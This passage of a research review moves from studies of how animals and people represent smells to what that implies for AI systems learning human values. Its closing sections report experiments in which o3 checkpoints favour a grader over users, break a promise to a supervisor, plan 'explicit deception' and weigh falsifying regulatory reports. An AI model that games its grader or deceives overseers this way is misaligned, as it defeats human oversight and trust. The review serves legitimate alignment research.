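Qian and colleagues attribute the match between species to metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that keeps living things alive. Most animals need to know whether fruit is ripe, meat has gone bad or a possible mate is healthy. Ripening, rot and illness each change which reactions run, and so which molecules escape into the air. Species with different receptors could therefore have evolved to detect the same groups of molecules.

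To test this, the team built metabolic reaction networks for 17 species from four kingdoms of life using MetaCyc, a database of known reactions. The metabolic distance between two molecules is the smallest number of reactions that turns one into the other. The team sampled 50 pairs of odorous molecules at each distance from 1 to 12 and compared their metabolic distances with their distances in the odor map and with two measures of structural difference.

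| How the distance between molecules is measured | Correlation with number of reactions | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Odor map | 0.93 | 14% |
| Difference in how often each chemical fragment occurs | 0.80 | 36% |
| Share of fragments not in common (Tanimoto distance) | 0.71 | 50% |

The correlation disappeared when the team corrupted the reaction network. In some cases, a single reaction greatly changed a molecule's structure but hardly moved it in the odor map.

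The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates how closely metabolism and smell agree. Pairs more than eight reactions apart are rare in the database, and sampling every distance equally gives them much more weight than random sampling would, which tends to raise the correlation. Many of the distant pairs may also come from the same few long pathways, in which case the 600 pairs are not independent observations. Nobody smelled these molecules for the test, either. They counted as odorous if they met a rule for which molecules can reach the receptors, and their positions in the map are the network's predictions.

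The researchers also examined whether a series of reactions moves through the map in a steady direction. For a pathway that starts at A, passes through B and ends at D, they calculated

smoothness at B = d(A, D) / (d(A, B) + d(B, D))

where d is the distance between two molecules. If B lies on the straight line from A to D, the score is 1. If all three are equally far apart, it is 0.5. Across 63 intermediate molecules, paths were significantly smoother in the odor map than in spaces based on structure alone.

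Their last test used 214 molecules found in 303 essential oils. They ranked all 22,791 pairs by distance and checked where pairs from the same oil fell. These pairs were closer than average on every measure, but the shift was about twice as large in the odor map as in the structural measures. For example, two molecules in orange oil share almost no fragments but lie close together in the map. Plants make both from the same starting material, geranyl diphosphate.

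### The reviewers' doubts

eLife published *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* with reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. One reviewer worried that ordinary chemical properties did nearly as well as the map, and that the difference between correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9 might come from a slightly curved relationship between chemical and perceptual similarity. The authors replied that the higher correlation halves the unexplained variation. They added that among pairs of molecules separated by the same number of reactions, structural distances vary more than distances on the map, and that fitting a curve would not reduce this variation.

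The reply deals with a simple curve but not with a deeper version of the objection. The network computes the odor map from molecular structure alone, so any information the map contains about metabolism must already be in the structure. The network learned from human labels which structural changes matter for smell. Enzymes usually alter only one part of a molecule, and many such changes may also have little effect on how the molecule fits a receptor. Smell could then match metabolism because both depend on chemistry, even if noses never evolved to track metabolism.

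The same reviewer pointed out that pentenal and pentenol, which the authors presented as structurally different, are very similar. The authors acknowledged that no measure of structural distance matched human intuition in every case. They also counted more than 25 pairs of molecules that were one reaction apart and close in the map despite differing greatly in structure, so their examples were not isolated. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Highlights a Hidden Order in Scents*, Pablo Meyer, who helped set up the first DREAM contest on smell, similarly thinks metabolism doesn't drastically improve on structural models but that "it does bring some extra information."

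Another objection is that people may call two molecules from the same essential oil similar because they have always smelled them together, and trade experts often name a smell after its source. If an expert describes two ingredients of orange oil as "orange", the network will learn to put them close together whatever their chemistry. But in recordings from animals, which don't use labels, pairs of molecules from the same oil also produced more similar responses in every dataset with more than five such pairs. Language therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Chemical similarity still could, since molecules from the same oil tend to have similar structures.

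The reviewer also found it puzzling that all animals should treat chemicals the same way, when species differ so much in the light and sound they detect. The authors replied that most land animals encounter similar smells, but that specialists may be exceptions. An animal that can live on high-cellulose plants, for example, might sort the smells of those plants differently from people. Studying such animals would be a good test of the metabolic hypothesis, because it predicts where the human map should fail.

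The hypothesis is harder to test where it allows exceptions. Qian and colleagues suggest that a single reaction that completely changes a smell could mark the boundary between two large innate categories of odor. Unless they can specify those boundaries in advance, almost any failed prediction could be explained as a boundary. Several of them also work for Osmo, which holds patents in this area.

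### What recordings from mice add

In mice and humans, nerve fibers from receptor cells of the same type meet in a small cluster called a glomerulus, on the surface of the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain. In *Shapley fields reveal mosaic chemotopic organization in the mouse olfactory bulb*, Milićević, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded which glomeruli responded to 59 odorants in four bulbs from three mice. They then predicted the responses from two descriptions of each molecule: a standard list of chemical features from the PubChem database, and a description from a graph neural network trained on human odor labels.

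The human-trained features did about as well as the standard ones. Predicting each glomerulus from the others recorded at the same time served as a benchmark, and both sets of features achieved roughly 70 to 80 percent of its improvement over guessing. Milićević and colleagues note that Qian's team also found no clear advantage for the odor map in the mouse bulb, though the map did better than conventional properties in the piriform cortex, the main smell area further into the brain. The cortex result is especially useful because the team compared distances directly, without fitting a model to the mouse data. Still, two brain areas are too few to establish a trend, and Qian's team saw no clear pattern across stages of processing in their datasets as a whole.

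To find which features drove each prediction, Milićević and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for a result among its contributors. They mapped this credit onto the surface of the bulb. Glomeruli sensitive to similar features tended to be near each other, but they formed an irregular mosaic that needed at least three chemical dimensions to describe, with no smooth progression like the one from low to high notes in the hearing system.

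The strongest pattern in the human-trained features had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of acids each glomerulus responded to. Most of the other leading patterns also each corresponded to a single chemical class. The researchers speculate that mice and humans have kept similar representations of smell, even though mice have about 1,100 working receptor genes and humans about 320. But chemistry alone could explain much of this agreement, because a network given a molecule's atoms and bonds can easily identify an acid, and acids tend to have recognizable smells.

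Mascart and colleagues turned mouse brain activity into English descriptions of odors. They used earlier recordings of the olfactory bulb in two mice, which they had summarized as 30 numbers per odor. For 59 of the odors, they also had descriptions written by people. They fitted a linear map from the mouse numbers to the embeddings of those descriptions, leaving out one odor at a time. They then used the map to predict the missing odor's embedding, and a model that turns embeddings into sentences to describe the odor.

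| Compared with a human description | Smaller scoring model | Larger scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Another human's description of the same odor | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Description generated from mouse activity | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Both scoring models placed the generated descriptions a little over halfway from chance to human agreement. This is a striking result for so few odors, but all the language came from people. The linear map learned from 58 human descriptions which patterns of mouse brain activity go with which kinds of sentence. This only requires that mice and people distinguish broadly the same groups of molecules, such as sulfur compounds and esters. Fitting the same map to the chemical properties of the 59 molecules would show how much the mouse brain activity adds. CIRANO, Mascart and colleagues' model that works from molecular structure, scored higher, though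 it had thousands of training examples.

### Recordings from people

Researchers studying smell in the human brain have mostly had to rely on scans, which can't pick out single cells. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) recorded from 2,416 units (single neurons or small groups of them) in 17 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. The patients smelled 15 odors and chose a name for each from four options. About 40 percent of the units in the piriform cortex responded differently to different odors.

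Patients picked the wrong name about a quarter of the time, so the team could separate the actual odor from what patients thought they smelled. Activity in the piriform cortex better predicted the actual odor, while activity in the hippocampus, an area important for memory, better predicted the name the patient chose. Odor descriptions probably reflect both, so a map trained on descriptions could match animals on the part that comes from the molecule, but not on the part that comes from human memory and knowledge.

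The division isn't strict, however, because some piriform neurons also responded to pictures. One fired for the smell of liquorice, a picture of it and the written word, and also for the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice candy. So even in an early smell area, the same neuron can respond to things that people encounter together. This fits the idea that experience of natural mixtures shapes odor categories, although a learned association between a candy and its flavoring isn't a product of evolution.

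Pleasantness may be the best candidate for a scale that people and animals share. Milićević and colleagues cite an analysis of 12 datasets from seven species, in which the main direction of brain activity often followed how pleasant people find the odors. But in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026) conclude that the human piriform cortex and amygdala represent pleasant and unpleasant odors separately. They analyzed brain scans of three people who each spent 18 hours in the scanner and smelled 160 odors. In both areas, a model trained on unpleasant odors couldn't predict how pleasant the pleasant ones were, or the reverse.

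That conclusion is tentative. In the piriform cortex, even a model trained on pleasant odors predicted the pleasantness of other pleasant odors with a correlation of only 0.05, so it had learned little that could transfer. If the conclusion holds up, the early smell areas have no single axis from foul to pleasant, although that axis dominates people's ratings. A machine could then match what people report about smells without matching how their brains first represent them.

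### Similar circuits without shared ancestry

Inheritance from a common ancestor could explain some of the agreement between humans and mice, whose smell receptors belong to the same broad gene family. It explains similarities with insects much less well, because flies and mice have receptors from different gene families and build their smell circuits through different developmental steps. Yet their circuits look alike. In both animals, each receptor cell normally has one type of receptor, cells of the same type meet in a glomerulus, and the signals then spread, apparently at random, to a much larger layer of cells.

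Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, tested whether an artificial network with no ancestry would arrive at this design. They gave it 50 receptor types, 500 receptor cells, 50 cells in a middle layer and 2,500 in a final layer, a simplified version of the fly's olfactory system. Each cell started with connections of random strength to every cell in the next layer. They trained the network to sort a million artificial odors into 100 classes. Each odor was a random pattern of receptor activity, and its class depended on which of 200 prototype patterns it was closest to.

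After training, the network classified about 75 percent of new odors correctly, compared with 1 percent for guessing. Each receptor cell had kept one receptor type, and each middle cell received signals from only one type of receptor cell. Cells in the final layer had between three and seven strong inputs on average, depending on the training settings, compared with about six in the fly.

The result depended on some of the researchers' choices. When they allowed connections from receptor cells to the middle layer to be negative as well as positive, the network was just as accurate but no longer formed glomeruli. They had also fixed the size of each layer, but in a second version, training determined how many cells were used at each step. About 50 were active in the middle step, which again matched the number of receptor types.

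*New AI-Based Framework Could Explain Why Evolution Gave So Many Species* (John, 2026) describes a newer Harvard study in which researchers trained model circuits to pass on as much information about odors as possible, rather than to classify them. The circuits again developed one receptor type per cell and separate glomeruli. The study also suggests why the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* is an exception, with several receptor types in one cell. This arrangement can be efficient when certain odor molecules often appear together, so the best circuit depends partly on the smells in an animal's surroundings.

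These experiments make it plausible that evolution found the same solution more than once. But they concern wiring, and two brains with the same wiring could still sort smells differently. The odors in Wang and colleagues' network were random patterns that weren't based on chemistry, so the network had no fruity or musky smells to discover. The network is evidence that learners converge on a way to process smells, but it provides little evidence about whether they converge on the same categories.

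### Metabolism as a hidden basis for smell

If odor similarity follows metabolism, then smell has a physical basis, which is a network of reactions rather than a single scale like wavelength. That would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it would mean that mosquitoes and people evolved similar odor spaces by living among organisms with much the same chemistry.

If human smell perception reflects metabolic relationships between molecules, smell would be a less demanding test of convergence. A model that agrees with people about smell might only be tracking biochemistry, much as a model that arranges colors correctly might only be tracking wavelength. Biochemistry is harder to track, though, because a wavelength is already a number, while a structural formula doesn't list the reactions that make a molecule. A model would have to work out metabolic relationships from other evidence,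 so its agreement with people would still be an achievement.

Metabolism can't be the whole basis for how people group smells. Nitro musks are synthetic, and no known metabolic pathway connects them to the large-ring musks that animals and plants make. A learner that knew metabolism perfectly would have no reason to group the two together as people do.

Chemical similarity remains the most serious rival explanation for the rest. As the authors acknowledge in their replies to reviewers, receptors in any species tend to respond to molecules of similar shape and composition. The map fails on gut receptors, which shows that not every kind of chemical similarity is enough. But noses of different species could still respond more strongly to the same features because they all detect small molecules that evaporate easily.

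The most direct way to separate the two would be to leave out odor descriptions. Qian and colleagues started with human labels and worked toward metabolism. Researchers could instead start with metabolism and test whether the number of reactions separating two molecules predicts how similar people find their smells, beyond what fingerprints predict. An earlier result that Qian's team cites hints that it might. In 2000, Chee-Ruiter reported that smelling *cis*-jasmone changed people's sensitivity to metabolically related molecules that were not otherwise similar in structure.

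A stronger test would train a model on chemical reactions, or on which molecules occur together in living things, and compare the model's distances between molecules with human judgments of how similar they smell. If the model did no better than molecular fingerprints, chemical similarity would be enough to explain why a human odor map works for mosquitoes. Pashakhanloo and Murthy's food study came close to this test, but its target was a language model's descriptions instead of human judgments.

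## What the evidence from smell implies for learning human values

Developers who want an AI system to respect people's values use much the same method that Lee and colleagues used for odors. They have no formula to work from, so they collect human judgments, such as which of two answers is better or whether an action is wrong, and train a model to predict those judgments.

The number of judgments a model needs depends on what it has already learned. Training the odor map required expert descriptions of about 5,000 molecules. If a network trained only on chemistry had already grouped the musks together, a few examples might have been enough to teach it the word "musk". Similarly, a machine that had formed the concepts of cruelty and fairness by itself could learn those words from a few examples.

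### Pointing at a concept the machine already has

Wentworth applied this idea to AI safety in *Alignment By Default*. In his argument, a powerful model first learns about the world from unlabeled data. It has to predict what people do, so it ends up with some representation of what they value. A modest amount of human feedback then directs the system toward that representation. Wentworth gave this about a 10 percent chance of producing an aligned AI without special effort, and suggested that many more elaborate proposals might have worse odds.

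He also separates the things people value from the values themselves. He said in his AXRP interview that people care about high-level objects, not quantum fields. He has put the chance that such objects are natural abstractions, which machines will also learn, at 85 percent or more. He is less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they can differ so much between distant cultures. Two people may share the concept of liberty and still disagree about how much security to give up for it. Similarly, a model of smell could group all the sulfur compounds correctly without representing that people dislike the smell of rotten eggs.

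An AI can't easily learn people's values by asking them what they want. Their answers may be inaccurate. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that he is extremely skeptical when somebody names kale salad as their favorite food. People also leave most of their wishes unstated. Someone who asks an AI how to make an exotic material doesn't want it to cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process, but probably wouldn't think to say so.

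A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives a reason to expect machines to represent human values. Knowing the right answer to a math problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, knowing what people are trying to achieve helps a system predict their behavior, even when they fail or explain their goals badly. But the commenter sees little reason to expect the system to have the same goals itself.

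### An experiment with fifty actions

If shared concepts make values easier to learn, a learner that judges similarity as people do should need less feedback and make fewer harmful choices. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride, and wearing a scary costume to a costume party.

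Two hundred people judged how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, such as morality, honesty and compassion, with 20 raters per scale. The average ratings were the values to learn.

Each learner received a fixed table of similarities between actions. The tables came from 20 language models. For 16 of them, the similarities were based on distances between the model's embeddings, and the other four models rated pairs of actions directly. The researchers measured each model's representational alignment by comparing its table with the human one, using representational similarity analysis (RSA). Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best model organized the actions quite differently from people.

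In the first phase, the learner could use only 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten options and received that action's human score with a little noise added. In the second phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback, so it had to judge them by their similarity to actions it had already tried. The table shows how representational alignment correlated with performance in the second phase. A bad choice is an action that people scored below 50.

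| Value | Correlation with average score | Correlation with number of bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Learners with more human-like tables did better on every value except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect difficulty is the exception because how hard an action is depends on who does it.

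The link was weaker in the first phase. For morality, the correlation with the average score was 0.36, and more human-like learners made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of 0.14). According to the paper, they took more actions scored just below 50 but far fewer of the worst ones.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. With 20 models, the 0.13 correlation reported for social status in the first phase could easily be due to chance. The researchers call it highly significant, presumably because they counted each model's 100 runs separately, even though all those runs used the same table. A model with a human-like table may also be better in other ways.

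Two further experiments are more convincing. In the first, the researchers gradually blended each model's table with the human one, and every model's performance improved. In the second, they gave learners a table based only on the number of characters in each description. On new actions, learners with the human table averaged 71 for morality and made about 18 bad choices in 1,000, while those with the length table averaged 52 and made 438.

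Learning with an inaccurate measure of similarity can be worse than learning without one. In simulations with invented scores, learners with badly corrupted similarity tables did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity.

Even the human table didn't always lead to good choices. For compassion, a learner using it made about 57 bad choices in the first phase but 410 on the new actions. The researchers split the actions at random, so compassionate options were probably available in most rounds of both phases. So judging similarity exactly as people do wasn't enough for the learner to learn from 25 examples what people consider compassionate.

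People's ratings of how similar two actions are may already partly reflect how wrong they think each action is, just as their ratings of how similar two smells are may partly reflect how pleasant they find each smell.

### How feedback spreads to a new action

Wynn and colleagues also work out mathematically why similarity matters. Suppose a learner has received scores y₁ and y₂ for two actions, where 0 is neutral. It considers a new action similar to each of them by an amount c, and considers the two old actions similar to each other by an amount p. In a simplified case of Gaussian process regression, a standard way to predict unknown scores from similar known ones, the learner predicts

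prediction = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Suppose two learners receive the same feedback, a score of −1 for stealing candy and −1 for stealing a quarter, and p is 0.5 for both. Each can then steal a bicycle. The first represents this as similar to the other thefts, with c = 0.6, so it predicts a score of 0.6 × (−2) / 1.5 = −0.8 and will probably avoid it. The second represents it as less similar, with c = 0.1, so it predicts −0.13, which is almost neutral, and it may steal the bicycle to find out what happens.

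The p in the formula discounts repetition, because two nearly identical lessons teach little more than one. Errors in p affect the prediction less than errors in c. In the example, lowering c by 0.5 changed the prediction by 0.67. If the learner had c right but took p to be 0 instead of 0.5, it would predict −1.2, an error of 0.4. Consistent with this, the average morality score on new actions in the experiment correlated more strongly with alignment between old and new actions (0.77) than with alignment among the old actions alone (0.50).

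If a learner relied on molecular fingerprints, feedback on a nitro musk would hardly change its prediction for a large-ring musk, even though both smell musky.

### What language models learn about morality

The thousands of labels needed to learn odors may be a poor guide to how many examples are needed to learn values, because English speakers seldom describe smells but often write about right and wrong. Wynn and colleagues gave their morality task to nine language models, which read the descriptions and made the choices themselves. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and the worst averaged about three.

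This is good news for teaching machines values, but it is not evidence of convergence, because these models learned their moral categories from human text, much as the odor map got its category of musk from trade experts. The optimistic argument can still work if text supplies the concepts, but it would then depend on how well people's writing covers the situations an AI will face, including new ones.

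Several recent studies look inside language models for these concepts. Most use Moral Foundations Theory, which explains moral judgments through a few basic concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models. They computed a direction for each concern in a model's representation by subtracting the model's average internal activity on contrasting scenarios from its average on scenarios about that concern.

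They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled. In all seven models trained only to predict text, each of the five directions distinguished posts about its concern from posts about social convention. Pushing a model's activity along a direction also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 cases. The concepts are therefore present before developers train a model to behave well, and they affect what it writes.

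Yu and colleagues go further and say that the models encode moral concepts in a way that matches the structure of human judgments, but the evidence for that is weaker. They guarantee only that every direction scored above 0.55 at separating the posts, where guessing gives 0.5. They also report the best layer for each concern, and picking the best of many layers raises the score even when no layer encodes that concern.

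*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested the structure more directly in three fairly small models. According to the theory, care, fairness and liberty should form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The models showed no sign of this, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. But six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance 10 percent of the time. The directions for the six concerns did share something that directions for non-moral topics lacked, with an average cosine of 0.26 compared with 0.01.

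A model can also rate morality accurately without keeping it separate from other kinds of value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote sentences about good and bad deeds with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave moral ratings that correlated with people's at 0.97, but its own ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and that of a correct sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29.

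Some models' price ratings also depended on morality. Cho and colleagues added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with the real prices. In closed models, grammar ratings were largely separate from moral ratings, but some of these models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, also gave price ratings that depended on morality. Reversing the moral direction inside the open models made their price ratings depend less on morality.

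### Trade-offs depend on distances

The representations in language models and vision models match more closely on which items are neighbors than on the exact distances between them. If the same is true of machines and people, a machine could group actions correctly and still weigh them wrongly.

In the theft example, suppose a second learner ranks all the similarities correctly but makes each one half as large. With c = 0.3 and p = 0.25, it predicts −0.48 for stealing the bicycle, compared with −0.8 for the first learner. Now suppose that taking the bicycle also brings a benefit worth +0.6, such as getting someone to a doctor sooner. The first learner's total is then −0.2, so it leaves the bicycle alone, while the second learner's total is +0.12, so it takes the bicycle. The rank correlation between their similarities is 1, so the alignment scores that Wynn and colleagues use would not reveal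 the difference.

Reblitz-Richardson's results on dilemmas raise a related difficulty, which is that a model's representation of a conflict between two concerns can't be worked out from its representations of each concern. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The model's direction for such conflicts between care and authority lay partly within the plane formed by its separate directions for care and authority. The overlap was 2.7 times that for a mismatched pair of concerns, but most of the dilemma's direction lay outside the plane. A language model wrote the scenarios, so the results might differ for real dilemmas.

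Developers can respond by asking people to judge the trade-offs directly. If people say which of two mixed outcomes they prefer, a learner can correct its distances. This requires more examples than the few in the optimistic argument, though, and the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of things people care about.

### Disagreement about values

People may disagree about values even more than about which smells they like. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into multiple-choice questions. Each option expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. The researchers calculated how often each model and each person chose each value.

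The ten language models, from American and Chinese companies, had almost identical profiles, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The average human profile and the average model profile had a correlation of 0.99, so the models had learned the average of a group whose members often disagree.

Some of the variation between people is noise. Each person answered only about 110 questions, and people gave the same answer to a repeated question just 69 percent of the time. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions, so their profiles are much more stable. All 47 people in the analysis were born and living in the United States, so the sample is little help in studying differences between cultures. The study by Wynn and colleagues has the same limitation, because its raters were English-speaking internet users in the US.

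A defender of the optimistic argument can reply that disagreement requires shared concepts. Two people who argue about how far liberty should outweigh security must both understand liberty and security. A machine that had those concepts could learn one person's priorities from that person's feedback, as a smell model could learn that someone can't stand androstadienone. But even with better representations, someone would still have to decide whose values a widely used system should follow.

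### Searching for the best option finds the errors

A model that predicts human values well on average may still be unsafe as a guide to action. Researchers test odor models on molecules they have chosen, but an AI system that plans will search for the options that its model of human values scores highest. Some options score highly only because the model is wrong about them.

Suppose predicted and true scores correlate at 0.5 and follow a joint normal distribution. Options with a predicted score four standard deviations above the mean will then have true scores only two above it, on average. The result can be much worse if the model is usually accurate but occasionally makes enormous mistakes, because a wide enough search will find them. Someone who searched a million chemicals for the strongest predicted musk would run into this problem, since musk is the descriptor that the odor map predicts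 worst.

Wynn and colleagues' learners had only ten options at a time and couldn't invent new ones, so their experiment hardly tests this danger. Wentworth describes an extreme version in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. If an AI's concept of "humans" only roughly matched ours, an AI with the goal of keeping humans around might replace us with something that fit its concept but needed fewer resources. The rough match would hold in ordinary situations and fail once the AI had enough power to change the world. He thinks that if natural abstractions exist and machines learn them, most human concepts will translate well enough to avoid this failure.

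Another response is to limit how much the system may change the world. Wentworth told AXRP that he expects one proposal of this kind to more or less work, but that the system couldn't do anything very interesting. For example, if you wanted a new material to start a new industry, a low-impact system would try to stop you.

### Representing values without acting on them

Huang and colleagues also gave their models and participants a standard questionnaire about their values. The answers correlated only weakly with their choices in the scenarios, at about 0.3 for models and 0.4 for people. A questionnaire and a set of practical dilemmas may measure different things, so this is only mild evidence of a gap between stated values and choices.

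Training can create a more serious gap. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes highly scored behavior more likely. As long as the grader rewards the right behavior, a model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

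They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

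A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. The test gives the two parties opposite preferences because a model told only the grader's preferences might reasonably infer that users share them. To check the method, the researchers trained models to satisfy one particular party. The method identified the right party every time on short programming tasks, but it was less reliable on harder tasks for the model trained to satisfy users.

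They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. On average, the later versions sided with the grader more. The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which two versions broke the promise:

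| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version broke its promise most often when it believed the leadership wanted honesty. In one transcript, it recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments and then planned what it called "explicit deception". It evidently understood what a promise was and what its developers wanted, but did not act on that understanding.

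These versions never had the safety training that a released model receives. The increase was smaller or mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions remembered the documents better, and concluded that this didn't account for the change. A second test, in which a model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

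The study also exposes a weakness in the optimistic argument. Højmark and colleagues describe the user, the developer and the grader as natural abstractions that are useful for any capable model to represent. If so, such a model will have both a concept of what people value and a concept of what the grader rewards. Human feedback fits both concepts except where the grader made a mistake, and in those examples it fits the second better. Wentworth recognized a version of this problem, in which a system learns to model how people collected the data instead of what they meant by it.

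Odor models face a milder form of the same ambiguity. A network that predicts how experts describe smells will reproduce the experts' mistakes, including any caused by impure samples. More labels from the same experts won't correct those mistakes.

Yudkowsky suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this step than about whether machines share our concepts. He doubts that current training methods can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose, even one that it represents well. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect training to do this either. He hopes, among other things, to find the relevant concept inside a trained system and aim the system's own search for plans directly at it. The steering experiments by Yu and colleagues are a small step in that direction, since they located moral concepts in a model and acted on them to change its answers to questionnaires.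 Nobody has shown that the same method would make o3 keep its promise.
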